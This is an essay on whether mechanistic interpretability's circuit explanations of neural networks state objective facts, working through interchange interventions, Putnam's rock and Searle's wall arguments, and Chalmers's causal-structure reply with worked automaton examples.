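# Whether Circuit Explanations of Neural Networks Describe Objective Facts or an Observer's Reading

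## The question and the concepts it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the insides of trained neural networks to explain what the networks do. Its findings are usually claims about parts, such as "this part of the network checks whether two inputs are equal". Such a claim sounds like an engineer's description of a component, although no engineer designed the component. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

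The claim about equality may be true in the way that "the heart pumps blood" is true, because of how the network works, regardless of what anyone thinks about it. Or "checks for equality" may be a reading that an observer could impose on almost any system with enough going on inside it. Philosophers have argued over this choice since the 1980s, mostly about brains, rocks and walls, and interpretability researchers now face it with neural networks.

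### Networks, algorithms and interventions

A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function is ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error.

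*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network with hand-chosen weights in which the claim about equality looks right on inspection. Two of its neurons take the inputs x₁ and x₂. One has weights 1 and −1 and the other has −1 and 1, so their activations are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Inputs of 1 and 0 give activations of 1 and 0, and swapping the inputs swaps the activations. Both activations are zero exactly when the inputs are equal.

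Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look for directions instead. If a layer's activations are treated as the coordinates of a point, a layer of two neurons gives a plane and a layer of a thousand gives a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed way of combining activations, such as "neuron one minus neuron two", and the resulting number may track something that no single neuron tracks. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour.

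An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, and a system implements an algorithm when it carries out that procedure. The older philosophical arguments mostly concern a simple kind, the finite automaton. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, defines it by a finite set of internal states and a table that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. A turnstile is an example. It is either locked or unlocked, a coin unlocks it, and it locks again after someone pushes through.

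A causal model is more convenient for networks. It consists of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from those of other variables. Geiger and colleagues use one with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of them 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂, B₂ is 1 if A₃ equals A₄, and the output C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. The model thus compares the inputs within each pair, then compares the two results.

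Suppose a network gives the right output on all sixteen possible inputs. We cannot tell from its outputs whether it follows this procedure, because another procedure gives the same sixteen answers. The second procedure compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, and then compares the results. Both procedures output 1 exactly when the number of ones in the input is even, but only the first checks whether A₁ and A₂ are equal.

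To tell the two apart, a researcher has to intervene, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and letting the rest of the system run. This tests a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Much of the work on networks uses the interchange intervention, which sets an internal variable to the value it takes on a different input. The Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two and stores that sum somewhere. On the input 1, 3, 5, the sum would be 4 and the output 9. On the input 4, 5, 6, the sum would be 9. The researcher runs the network on 1, 3, 5 but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the sum with those from 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 5, or 14, and getting that result is one piece of evidence for it. The share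 of such swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The same test distinguishes the two procedures for comparing pairs. Both output 1 on the input 0, 0, 0, 0. The researcher takes the part that supposedly holds "A₁ equals A₂" and replaces its activations with those from the input 0, 1, 0, 0. If the claim is right, the part's value changes from "equal" to "unequal" and the output changes to 0. If the part instead holds "A₁ equals A₃", its value is the same on both inputs, so the output stays at 1.

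Differences of this sort turn up in trained networks too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained thirty small networks to report whether the number of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even. All thirty were perfectly accurate. The team then looked for the smallest set of neurons that, when swapped between two inputs, made the output follow the other input more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two neurons, nineteen needed three and one needed four. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing a sentence with the right name took three attention heads (components that carry information between words). In five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed, it took two. Equally accurate networks can therefore differ internally, although a difference in size need not be a difference in algorithm,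 since one network may spread over three neurons what another keeps in two. The count also depends on the threshold. At 95 per cent, some of the models that had needed two heads needed three.

### Four worries about the claim

So the claim about equality is testable. Critics have given several reasons to doubt that passing the test is enough to make the claim true, and people tend to conflate these reasons.

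The most radical possibility is triviality, the view that the criterion of implementation is so lax that every system, or nearly every one, implements every algorithm. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, and John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Chalmers (1996) sets out to refute Putnam's claim in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. Frances Egan observes that if Putnam and Searle are right, any computational explanation of thought is utterly trivial.

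Non-uniqueness is weaker. Most algorithms fail the criterion, but several incompatible ones pass. This is a problem when researchers offer two accounts as *the* explanation of the same behaviour and no permitted experiment favours either. It is harmless for one system to run several different programs at once, as the computer on Chalmers's desk runs a text editor and a clock.

A spurious fit is a false explanation that passes the test. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports spurious fits from distributed alignment search, a method that trains a mapping between a network and a proposed algorithm. On two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, the method used pathways through other directions in the network to imitate a variable that the network did not have.

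An explanation can also depend on the interests of the person who wants it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these is the real level. A popular tool for extracting features from language models finds more or fewer features, and coarser or finer ones, depending on settings the experimenter picks.

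The claim would be completely empty only if triviality were true, meaning that every system implements every computation. A claim has content to the extent that it rules something out, and "this part checks whether two inputs are equal" would then rule out nothing. It would be true of the trained network, the same network before training, and the desk under the computer. Chalmers likewise says that his account would be vacuous only in that case.

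A narrower triviality would be nearly as damaging. Suppose a criterion counted a network as implementing every algorithm that yields the same outputs. The claim about equality would still exclude networks with the wrong outputs, but it would add nothing to a record of the network's behaviour, and researchers look inside a network to learn more than that record contains. Geiger and colleagues discuss a recent theorem of roughly this kind, so the worry applies to networks as well as to rocks.

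The other worries do less damage to the idea that circuit explanations describe objective facts. If three algorithms pass and a thousand fail, the researcher has learned a lot, but can't call any one of the three "the" algorithm. Anyone who calls a fit spurious accepts that something about the network makes the explanation false, so they can hardly conclude that there is no fact to get wrong. An observer's interests affect which explanation they choose, but need not determine which explanations are true.

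### Three senses of "relative"

People on both sides say that implementation is "relative", and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

Searle argues that computation is observer-relative, meaning that it exists only relative to someone's assignment of meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he writes, "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." He compares them to chairs. We might find objects in nature with the shape of a chair, but nothing functions as a chair except relative to people who use it or regard it as one. Searle thinks that a tighter, causal definition of computation could probably stop every wall from running every program, but that computation would be observer-relative even then.

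*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies directly by separating the labels an observer gives from the causal organisation of the system. Someone has to decide that a certain voltage counts as "1", but which later states depend on that voltage is not up to an observer. In the hand-built network, an observer supplies the word "equal", but both neurons sit at zero exactly when the inputs match, whatever anyone calls it. How far this answers Searle depends on how much "checks" is taken to mean. He allows that we could discover in a brain a pattern of events with the same form as a running program, but he denies that finding the pattern amounts to finding a computation. His argument therefore does not apply if the interpretability researcher makes claims only about the causal pattern and the consequences of changing it.

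Geiger and colleagues describe another kind of relativity. On their account, a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations, which are ways to re-express the activations as new variables. The same network may contain nothing that stands for equality if only single neurons count as variables, but may contain such a variable if directions count too. Similarly, a train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage but moves at a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the track, and someone can be wrong about either speed. Claims about implementation and claims about speed are both objective in the sense that matters for this question, because once their terms are fixed, they are true or false whatever anyone believes or wants.

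The comparison with velocity also shows how such a claim can become trivial. For any ordinary speed, there is *some* frame in which the passenger moves at that speed, so a claim that says only "in some frame" is true of everything. An implementation claim that permits any translation runs the same risk. Physicists avoid the problem by naming the frame. Naming the class of translations is not quite enough, because a class contains many translations and the claim is true if any one of them works. The class must also be narrow enough that the claim can be false of a network.

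The network sometimes constrains the choice of coordinates. Barez and colleagues explain that where a network applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, individual neurons have a special role in the calculation. In the main channel between a language model's layers, no operation singles out individual neurons, so a rotated set of coordinates describes the computation equally well.

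Explanations are also relative to a purpose. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers almost never want to understand one fixed behaviour of one network at one moment. They want to know what the network will do on new inputs or after further training, and an algorithm that it implements only under a contorted translation may not help with either. Williams and colleagues would judge a breakdown into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control, rather than by whether it matches a unique real structure. Chalmers concedes that implementation is "interest-relative" to a very limited extent, because one object contains many computational systems, but still calls it an "entirely objective" question whether a given system implements a given computation.

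These positions are compatible as long as purposes only determine which true description we choose. They are harder to reconcile if purposes also determine which translations are permitted. Geiger and colleagues expect something like this, since they think the right restrictions may well differ between brains and networks and from task to task. Even then, a description can be wrong, just as a navigator who picks a reference frame for convenience can still get the ship's speed wrong.

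### Why networks are a good test

The dispute is easier to investigate in neural networks than in brains or in objects such as rocks. Nobody can record all the activity in a brain, let alone overwrite any chosen part of it. As for rocks, Chalmers admits that as long as the fundamental constituents of matter remain unknown, no one can prove that they do not implement every computation, since every proton might have an infinitely rich inner structure. A neural network has a finite list of variables. A researcher can read any activation, replace it, and rerun the network with everything else unchanged, limited mainly by computing power. If two researchers with this access disagree over whether a part checks for equality, either one of them still needs to run an experiment or they disagree about what counts as checking.

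## Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Whether something checks for equality depends on what it means to implement an algorithm. The simplest account of implementation is very easy to satisfy, and Hilary Putnam and John Searle both exploited this.

### The simple mapping account

On the simple mapping account, a physical system implements a model, such as a finite automaton, when its changes of state match the model's. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel states this as two conditions. First, there is a way to group the system's microscopic states into types, and a function f that pairs each type with a state of the model. Second, if the model's rules lead from state m₁ to state m₂, then whenever the system is in a type that f pairs with m₁, it goes into a type that f pairs with m₂.

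A turnstile meets both conditions. Countless arrangements of its atoms count as "locked" and countless others as "unlocked", and a coin takes it from any locked arrangement to an unlocked one. The account also explains how an abacus and a laptop can carry out the same addition. However, neither condition limits how we group the states. In every arrangement that counts as "locked", a bolt blocks the arm, but the account would also accept a group whose members have nothing in common except that somebody put them on a list.

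### Putnam's construction

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam used lists of that kind to argue that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. An open system, such as a rock in the sun, is one that its surroundings can affect. The automata in this first result have no inputs or outputs and only step from state to state.

Putnam needed two premises from physics. The first is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, except perhaps at scattered points. The second is that an open system is never in exactly the same total state twice. He argued for the second by saying that signals from natural clocks reach and affect every ordinary object, so its total state is different at every moment.

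Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and switches at every step, so it runs ABABABA. We can divide seven minutes of the rock's existence into one-minute stretches and call the groups of physical states it passes through in each minute s₁ to s₇. By the second premise, these groups do not overlap. We then define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock is in A for the first minute, B for the second, A for the third and so on, so throughout the seven minutes it switches between A and B as the automaton's table requires.

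Other definitions make the same seven minutes a run of a different automaton, for example one with three states that it visits in a cycle:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

Putnam used the continuity premise to answer the objection that being in A does not make the rock go into B, since A is only a list of four different states. The fields just outside the rock also carry the clocks' signals, and they have to join smoothly onto the fields inside. The conditions at the rock's surface at a given moment therefore fit only one of the states on the list. Putnam counted the connection between A and B as causal because someone with unlimited powers of calculation, told that the rock is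 in A and what the conditions at its surface are, could work out which state it is in and that B comes next.

Ian Hinckfuss had raised a similar possibility earlier, in an example that William Lycan reported in 1981. A transparent pail of spring water stands in the sun, full of convection currents, bacteria and molecular activity. For a short time, a great many events in the water might happen to match the organisation of a human mind. Putnam's argument doesn't need such a coincidence, because he defines the states to fit the run.

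Putnam's second result extends the argument from rocks, which have no inputs or outputs, to systems that have both. Any such system realises every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs, whatever the automaton's internal states. The inputs and outputs are fixed, but each internal state is still defined as a list of physical states. Putnam concluded that saying a system has a certain internal organisation means only that it behaves as if it did.

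For a neural network, this is the narrower triviality, in which a claim about the inside adds nothing to a record of the outputs. Suppose again that a network gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs of the pair-comparison task, and that its first layer has a different pattern of activations for each input. We can define "A₁ equals A₂" as the list of the eight patterns that occur when A₁ and A₂ match, and "A₁ equals A₃" as the list of the eight that occur when A₁ and A₃ match. We can do the same for the remaining pairs. On the simple mapping account, the network then follows both procedures, and so does any other network with the same outputs and sixteen distinct patterns.

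Curtis-Trudel argues that if every physical system ran every program, we could no longer predict or explain a system's behavior by citing the program it runs. Learning that a robot runs a certain path-finding program should let us predict its route, but it doesn't if the robot also runs every other path-finding program. Similarly, we might explain why a laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n items by saying that it uses selection sort. That explanation fails if the laptop also implements mergesort, which takes time proportional to n log n.

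### Where the lists come from

Curtis-Trudel also reconstructs the proof with less physics than Putnam used. The object needs only as many groups of states as the model has states. A standard technique from logic then defines a relation among the groups that exactly copies the model's transitions. This seems insufficient, because the object need not follow that relation, and the second condition of the simple mapping account requires that the object actually go into the next state. Putnam's lists meet that condition because he takes them from the sequence of states the object went through during the run.

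They meet it only for that run. Suppose we fix the two lists at the end of the seventh minute and watch the eighth. The rock enters a new state, s₈, which is on neither list. We can add it to B, but our only reason for choosing B comes from the automaton's table, not from anything about the rock. The lists also don't specify what would have happened if someone had heated the rock in the third minute, and Chalmers's reply to Putnam begins with cases like this, which never occurred.

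Curtis-Trudel would rather accept that every system implements every model and deny that this makes implementation trivial. Curtis-Trudel compares implementation to counting a pile of playing cards, an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. We get fifty-two if we count cards, one if we count packs, and very many other numbers if we count units such as half-cards or quarter-cards. Counting is still not trivial, because the conversation determines what we are counting. Similarly, a claim about implementation may have plenty of content relative to one labelling of the system's states, even if every model fits under some labelling.

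The comparison works for labels whose meaning we settle beforehand. "Fifty-two" can be the wrong answer because "card" does not mean "whatever makes the total come to fifty-two". Putnam's A is defined in nearly that way, as whatever makes the run come out as ABABABA. An interpretability researcher who fits a mapping to a network's recorded activations is somewhere between these two cases. The mapping may pick out something that the network uses, or it may only list the recorded activations alongside the labels assigned to them. To find out which, the researcher has to test the mapping on cases that were not used to choose it.

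### Searle's two arguments

Searle reached a similar conclusion in a different way in his 1990 address and restated it in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He gave two arguments, and the second does not depend on the first.

The first starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation as operations on 0s and 1s. A laptop contains no literal numerals, so all that matters is whether something in it can serve as 0s and 1s. Defenders of the computer model of the mind welcomed this freedom. Ned Block described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn imagined pigeons that implement a Turing machine by pecking. Searle replied that nobody claims you can make a carburettor out of pigeons. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made of. If a computer only needs parts that can be assigned 0s and 1s, there is no such limit, and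 everything is a computer. By this standard, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the program's formal structure, and a big enough wall would run any program.

Unlike Putnam, Searle gave no construction. He claimed that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description, but it does not follow that his wall implements WordStar. He assumed the wall contained the right pattern, which is plausible only if patterns can be as disjointed as Putnam's lists. WordStar is also more than a single sequence of states, because what it does next depends on which key someone presses.

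The biologist John Maynard Smith made a different objection in an exchange of letters with Searle in The New York Review of Books. He argued that anything that obeys physical laws can be simulated on a computer, but that this does not make it a computer. We can use a computer to simulate digestion, but we cannot use the digestive tract to simulate an aeroplane. This seems right about stomachs and walls, but the argument relies on what people can use a thing for, and Searle readily agreed that computation depends on use.

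Searle was prepared to give up the wall example and accept a tighter definition of computation that would probably exclude it. He pointed to unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali for such a definition. It would require causal relations among the program's states and a mechanism that is situated in the real world and that people can program and control. He also accepted that engineers regard the universal result as a quirk of Turing's definitions.

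Searle's second argument is that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. Syntax here means the formal properties of symbols, such as being a 0 or a 1, regardless of what the symbols stand for. We can measure an object's mass, but we can't measure whether it is a 0, because it is a 0 only if someone treats it as one. Searle thought the same problem would arise if we dropped the numerals and described only distinct physical states and the transitions between them, because someone would still have to assign those states a role.

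Searle made this claim more firmly in his address than in his letter to The New York Review of Books. In the address he said that, given the usual definition, there could never be facts that make brain processes computational. In the letter he said only that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the idea of being "intrinsically" a digital computer, and that somebody might still succeed.

### Labels and what survives a change of labels

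We can test the second argument on the turnstile. We can call its locked state 0 and its unlocked state 1, or the other way round. If we swap the two names throughout the table, the table looks different but describes the same machine. A coin still takes it from the state in which the arm is stuck to the state in which the arm turns. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* generalizes this by proposing that a property belongs to the system itself if it holds under every renaming that leaves the system's dynamics unchanged. By this criterion, it is a property of the turnstile that a coin moves it out of one state and a push moves it back, but not that its locked state is 1.

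Searle's point about symbols shows that we choose how to label a system's states, but not that we choose the causal pattern among them. To conclude that computation is observer-relative, he needs the further premise that no causal pattern counts as computation until someone assigns it a role. He states this premise confidently, but his point about symbols does not support it.

Searle's better reason for thinking that causal patterns are not enough is that they do not explain anything. He asked how nails use the impact of the hammer and the density of the wood to compute how far to travel. The depth does depend on both, but we learn nothing about hammering by supposing that the nail runs an algorithm. He allowed that a program-like pattern in a brain would let us predict later stages from earlier ones, but said it would not tell us how the brain works. He offered a 1959 study of the frog's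 eye as an example of a proper explanation. It describes nerve fibres that fire, and keep firing, when a sharp edge of any shape moves into their field and stops, but that do not respond when the lights go on or off.

This example seems to count against him. The description of the fibre specifies what makes it fire and what does not affect it, across a range of situations. "These two neurons are both at zero exactly when the inputs match" is the same kind of description, so it can help to explain how a network compares inputs if the fibre's description helps to explain how a frog sees. The nail is different because the supposed algorithm adds no internal step that anyone could interfere with. The claim that a network first computes whether A₁ equals A₂ does add such a step, and an interchange intervention can show that it is missing.

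Some philosophers keep part of Searle's view by separating implementation from computation. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) argues that to compute, a system must implement an automaton, represent things, and have internal relations that mirror relations among the things it represents. A stomach could then implement an automaton without computing. A researcher who finds a circuit could leave open whether the network computes in this sense, because the claim about the circuit requires only implementation.

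### The mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a recent version of Searle's second argument, Lerchner (2026) gives a more detailed account of labelling. He argues that computation requires a "mapmaker", a conscious agent who divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, is mainly concerned with whether AI systems could be conscious, but his case depends on a claim about implementation. He grants that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage without anyone's help, which he calls discretisation. But he argues that only a mapmaker can treat that voltage as a symbol from a fixed set, such as 0 and 1, which he calls "alphabetization".

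Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. The sequence can be read as a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of stock prices, depending on the decoding key. Nothing about the voltages favours any of these readings. He also points out that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in a circuit but makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. He infers that the dynamics of a computation depend entirely on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics.

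*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* separates two kinds of choice in these examples. The first is a choice of names, such as the key for the melody. Whichever key we use, we expect the same voltages after any interference with the device, so no key can be wrong. The second is a choice of which physical states to group together, and this one can be wrong. An engineer who counts 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol is assuming that the next transistor responds to both in the same way. If that transistor switches at 2.05 volts, the assumption is false, whatever the mapmaker stipulates. The mapmaker chooses which differences to ignore, but the physics determines whether the circuit then behaves as expected, so it is too strong to say that the computation depends entirely on the mapmaker.

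Lerchner extends his argument to neural networks. He says their activations are already symbols from a finite set because they are floating-point numbers. Even if he is right and the chip performs arithmetic only relative to its designers' conventions, those conventions are the same for every hypothesis about the network running on it. They therefore do not help decide whether one of the network's layers compares A₁ with A₂ or with A₃.

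Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend the need for a mapmaker on broader grounds. They argue that physical facts alone never settle what the states are, where the system ends or how the description maps onto it, so someone has to decide. Neuroscientists can require that the parts of a model correspond to parts of the mechanism, but this only narrows the choice.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* largely concedes the point. It claims that once a scientist has fixed the boundary, the variables and the permitted interventions, the system's own responses determine the right level of detail. Even that requires a measure of which level is best, and the paper acknowledges that different measures can pick different levels in the same system. The reply therefore establishes that a description can be wrong about the network after we have made all our choices, though not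 that there is one correct description. This is enough for objectivity in the sense that matters here. Bishop and Nasuto would need to show that, even after we have made those choices, the physical facts do not determine whether a description is right. Pointing out that we make choices does not show this.

The companion paper *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) addresses Putnam's rock more directly. It requires a mapping to hold across all the inputs and perturbations over which the computation is defined. Kanai and Ma add this requirement to rule out a mapping that someone reads off a single recorded run, so the lists for ABABABA fail.

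Putnam's second result is harder to avoid. In earlier work, Kanai and Ma treated two internal states as the same if every possible sequence of further inputs would lead from both to the same outputs. That definition covers inputs that never occur, so it requires much more than agreement on one run. But it still makes a lookup table equivalent to any mechanism with the same behaviour, and it would not distinguish the two ways of comparing pairs. Kanai and Ma now consider it incomplete for this reason, and add interventions on the system's internal parts and measurements of the results.

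Kanai and Ma also want the states in the mapping to be the system's own. In their example, an observer devises a clever code for a system's internal states that tracks some computation across all the relevant inputs but fails when someone perturbs the system. They say that this system implements the computation without "intrinsically" realising it. That seems to conflict with their own definition, which already requires an implementation to hold up under perturbation, unless the computation was never defined over the perturbations that break the code. Someone has to specify which perturbations the computation is defined over, and if that list were short enough, contrived codes would again count as implementations.

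## Chalmers's reply: causal structure with many parts

On Chalmers's account, a system implements an automaton only if it matches every row of the automaton's table of state transitions. For each row, being in a physical state that counts as the row's starting state would have to cause the system to enter one that counts as the row's next state. He calls this a strong conditional because it must hold even in situations that never arise.

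### Why the rock fails

Even the transitions that Putnam's rock went through were not reliable. It was in A during the third minute and B during the fourth, but if a cloud had covered the sun in between, it might have entered a physical state assigned to neither A nor B. Chalmers argues that even someone with unlimited powers of calculation could not predict B without knowing the conditions at the rock's surface during the following minute. Taking those conditions as given comes close to assuming the next state instead of deriving it.

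Putnam matched only a trace, the sequence of states in a single run, so the rock also has nothing that matches the rows of the table it never reached. Suppose the table has further states C and D, and C leads to D. The lists from the seven minutes do not cover C. We could pick some physical states that the rock was never in and call them C, but we would have no reason to think they lead to anything we have called D.

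Putnam had dismissed counterfactuals such as "if the system had not been in A, it would not have gone into B" because their truth depends on which imagined situation is most like the actual one, which he thought too vague to rely on. Chalmers does not need such counterfactuals, because he requires instead that the system go into B however it came to be in A. He compares this requirement to the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

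*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a limited time, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers can accept this, so the dispute is over whether a trace is enough. Tim Maudlin had raised a related puzzle about consciousness. If we disable a part that is idle throughout a run, some of the counterfactuals become false, yet it is hard to believe that any experience during that run would change. Even if a trace is enough for experience, it is not enough for a claim about a circuit. To say that a part checks whether two inputs are equal is to say what it does both when they match and when they don't, and a recording of the activations on one input does not perform that check.

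### A clock and a dial

Chalmers himself shows that these failures are easy to repair. He imagines a system that contains a clock and a dial. The clock goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it. The dial has as many positions as we need and stays where someone puts it. Both can be ordinary things, since radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock as a dial. He then proves that every "physical system containing a clock and a dial will implement every inputless FSA" (finite-state automaton).

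Take an automaton with eight states, named 000 to 111. Four of them (001, 010, 100 and 111) never change. The others each lead to one of these: 000 to 001, 011 to 010, 101 to 100, and 110 to 111. A clock and a four-position dial implement this automaton if we pair their states with the automaton's as follows:

| Dial position | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 or later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 001 |
| 2 | 011 | 010 |
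| 3 | 101 | 100 |
| 4 | 110 | 111 |

From any cell, the next tick of the clock leads to the correct cell, even for dial positions that nobody ever uses. If someone had set the dial to 3 at the start, the device would have gone from 101 to 100. We can do the same for any automaton without inputs. We assign dial position 1 to the run that begins in the automaton's initial state, the next position to a run that begins in a state not yet covered, and so on until the runs cover every state. The clock must never run out of states, because its last state would have no successor. Chalmers thinks that most continuous systems probably contain such a clock.

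So Putnam's first result still holds in a slightly weaker form. Chalmers attributes this to the kind of automaton Putnam chose. Without inputs, each state has exactly one successor, so the automaton's transition table consists of a few chains that end in loops, and a very simple object can implement them.

When an automaton has inputs, a state can have several successors. Each row of the table then has the form (S, I) → (S′, O), which means that in state S, input I leads to state S′ and output O. Chalmers says that a system implements such an automaton if there is a mapping f from the system's internal states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's such that the following holds for every row: if the system is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o with f(o) = O. A clock and a dial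 can't meet this condition for a turnstile, because the clock ticks the same way whether or not anyone inserts a coin.

### A memory of past inputs

Chalmers finds a way around this condition too. An input memory is a part of a system that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Any system with both an input memory and a dial implements every automaton whose outputs depend on inputs in the same way as the system's do.

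For the turnstile, we use the table to work out whether each possible sequence of inputs, such as "coin, coin, push", would leave it locked or unlocked. We then put the memory state for that sequence on the corresponding list. No memory state has to go on both lists, because each belongs to a single sequence. If another coin arrives, the memory moves to the state for the longer sequence, which is already on the right list. The dial supplies any states that no sequence of inputs would reach.

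The result has some odd consequences. Chalmers describes a device that outputs 0 for every number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first device, it implements the second. He finds this counterintuitive but concludes that we have to accept it for automata of this kind. The result also suggests that a giant lookup table, which lists an output for every series of inputs, would implement any automaton with the same behaviour.

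A neural network can contain something very like an input memory, as the pair-comparison network with sixteen distinct activation patterns does. Its list for "A₁ equals A₂" is right for every input the network could receive, and so is its list for "A₁ equals A₃". Testing a mapping on cases that were not used to choose it can't separate the two procedures, because the lists already cover every case. To separate them, the researcher has to set the network's internal activations to combinations that no input produces.

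### Automata with parts

We might object that the record of inputs has no effect on what the device does, and require that the states in an implementation be causally relevant. Chalmers doubts that this requirement would work, but leaves the question open. In the device that always outputs 0, the calculation about primes also makes no difference to the output. Instead, he uses a kind of automaton whose states have internal structure.

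In a combinatorial state automaton (CSA), a state is a list of parts [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each with a finite number of possible values. Each part has its own rule, which determines its next value from some or all of the current part values and inputs. To implement a CSA, a system's internal state must divide into components [s¹, s², …, sⁿ], each in its own physical region, and each component's physical states must map onto the values of the corresponding part. For every combination of part values and inputs, the physical states that map onto it must reliably cause the system to enter states and produce outputs that map onto those the rules prescribe.

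The eight-state automaton was a CSA in disguise. Each digit in a name such as 011 gives the value of one part. Three parts with two values each make 2³ = 8 whole states, and three rules replace the eight rows of the table:

- The first part keeps its value.
- The second part keeps its value.
- The third part becomes 1 if the first two are equal and 0 if they are not.

If we treat the eight states as unstructured, we can choose eight lists of physical states more or less freely. Treating them as combinations leaves only six lists to choose, two for each region, and these have to give the right result in all eight combinations. For example, the physical states that count as "the first part is 1" have to work with all four combinations of the other two parts.

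The clock and dial now fail because the first two parts don't have separate regions. We read both off the same dial in the table above, where the first part is 1 at positions 3 and 4 and the second is 1 at positions 2 and 4. We could replace the dial with two separate switches, but that leaves only the clock for the third part. The clock does the same thing however the switches are set, so it can't go to 1 when they match and to 0 when they don't. The device would need a component that responds to both switches, and that component would actually compare them.

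Chalmers estimates how hard the definition is to satisfy for a CSA with a thousand parts and ten possible values for each. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ whole states, so there are at least that many conditions on which state follows which. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states meets them all is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This figure is less decisive than it looks, because the definition requires only that *some* choice of physical states work, and Putnam chose his states after the event. The better reason to expect an arbitrary system to fail is that its parts have to respond to one another in every combination, which is also why the clock fails.

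Chalmers checks whether a more elaborate memory could also get round this. Because each part's next value usually depends on the other parts, each part would have to copy the full contents of all of them at every step, not just keep its own record of the inputs. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after a hundred steps they would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times their original length. He concludes that no practically possible system works like this. An astronomically large one would still pass, though he thinks it shouldn't.

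That argument is weaker for an algorithm that finishes quickly. Two rounds of copying among three parts make the records only nine times as long, and many networks have room for that. But copying would not make the network's outputs correct after a researcher recombined the parts.

### Many computations, but not all

Chalmers accepts that everything computes something. Every object implements the automaton with a single state, most implement one that alternates between two states, and anything that implements a complicated computation also implements many simpler ones. A system's computation may also be unrelated to what makes the system interesting. A stomach implements some computation, but that is not why it digests, since a computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything.

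Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that accounts designed to block Putnam's result still allow a weaker one, that a single system can implement several different automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts this even for minds, and would expect two minds if one piece of matter implemented two independent automata that were each sufficient for a mind. His answer is consistent, but if a network implements two algorithms, his definition gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

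### Buckets and natural states

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) argued that the lists of physical states are still too easy to rig. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* describes Godfrey-Smith's example of a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. It needs three states, for no money, 5 cents and 10 cents. Suppose we drop the coins into a bucket of water instead. Each coin leaves the water in a state it has never been in before and makes ripples unlike any others. An engineer with enormous knowledge of the bucket could build a sensor that releases a can after exactly the ripples that should count as a sale. The bucket then has the right dispositions for every sequence of coins, but the water states that count as "10 cents" may have nothing else in common. Godfrey-Smith concluded that we need to restrict which physical states can go on the same list.

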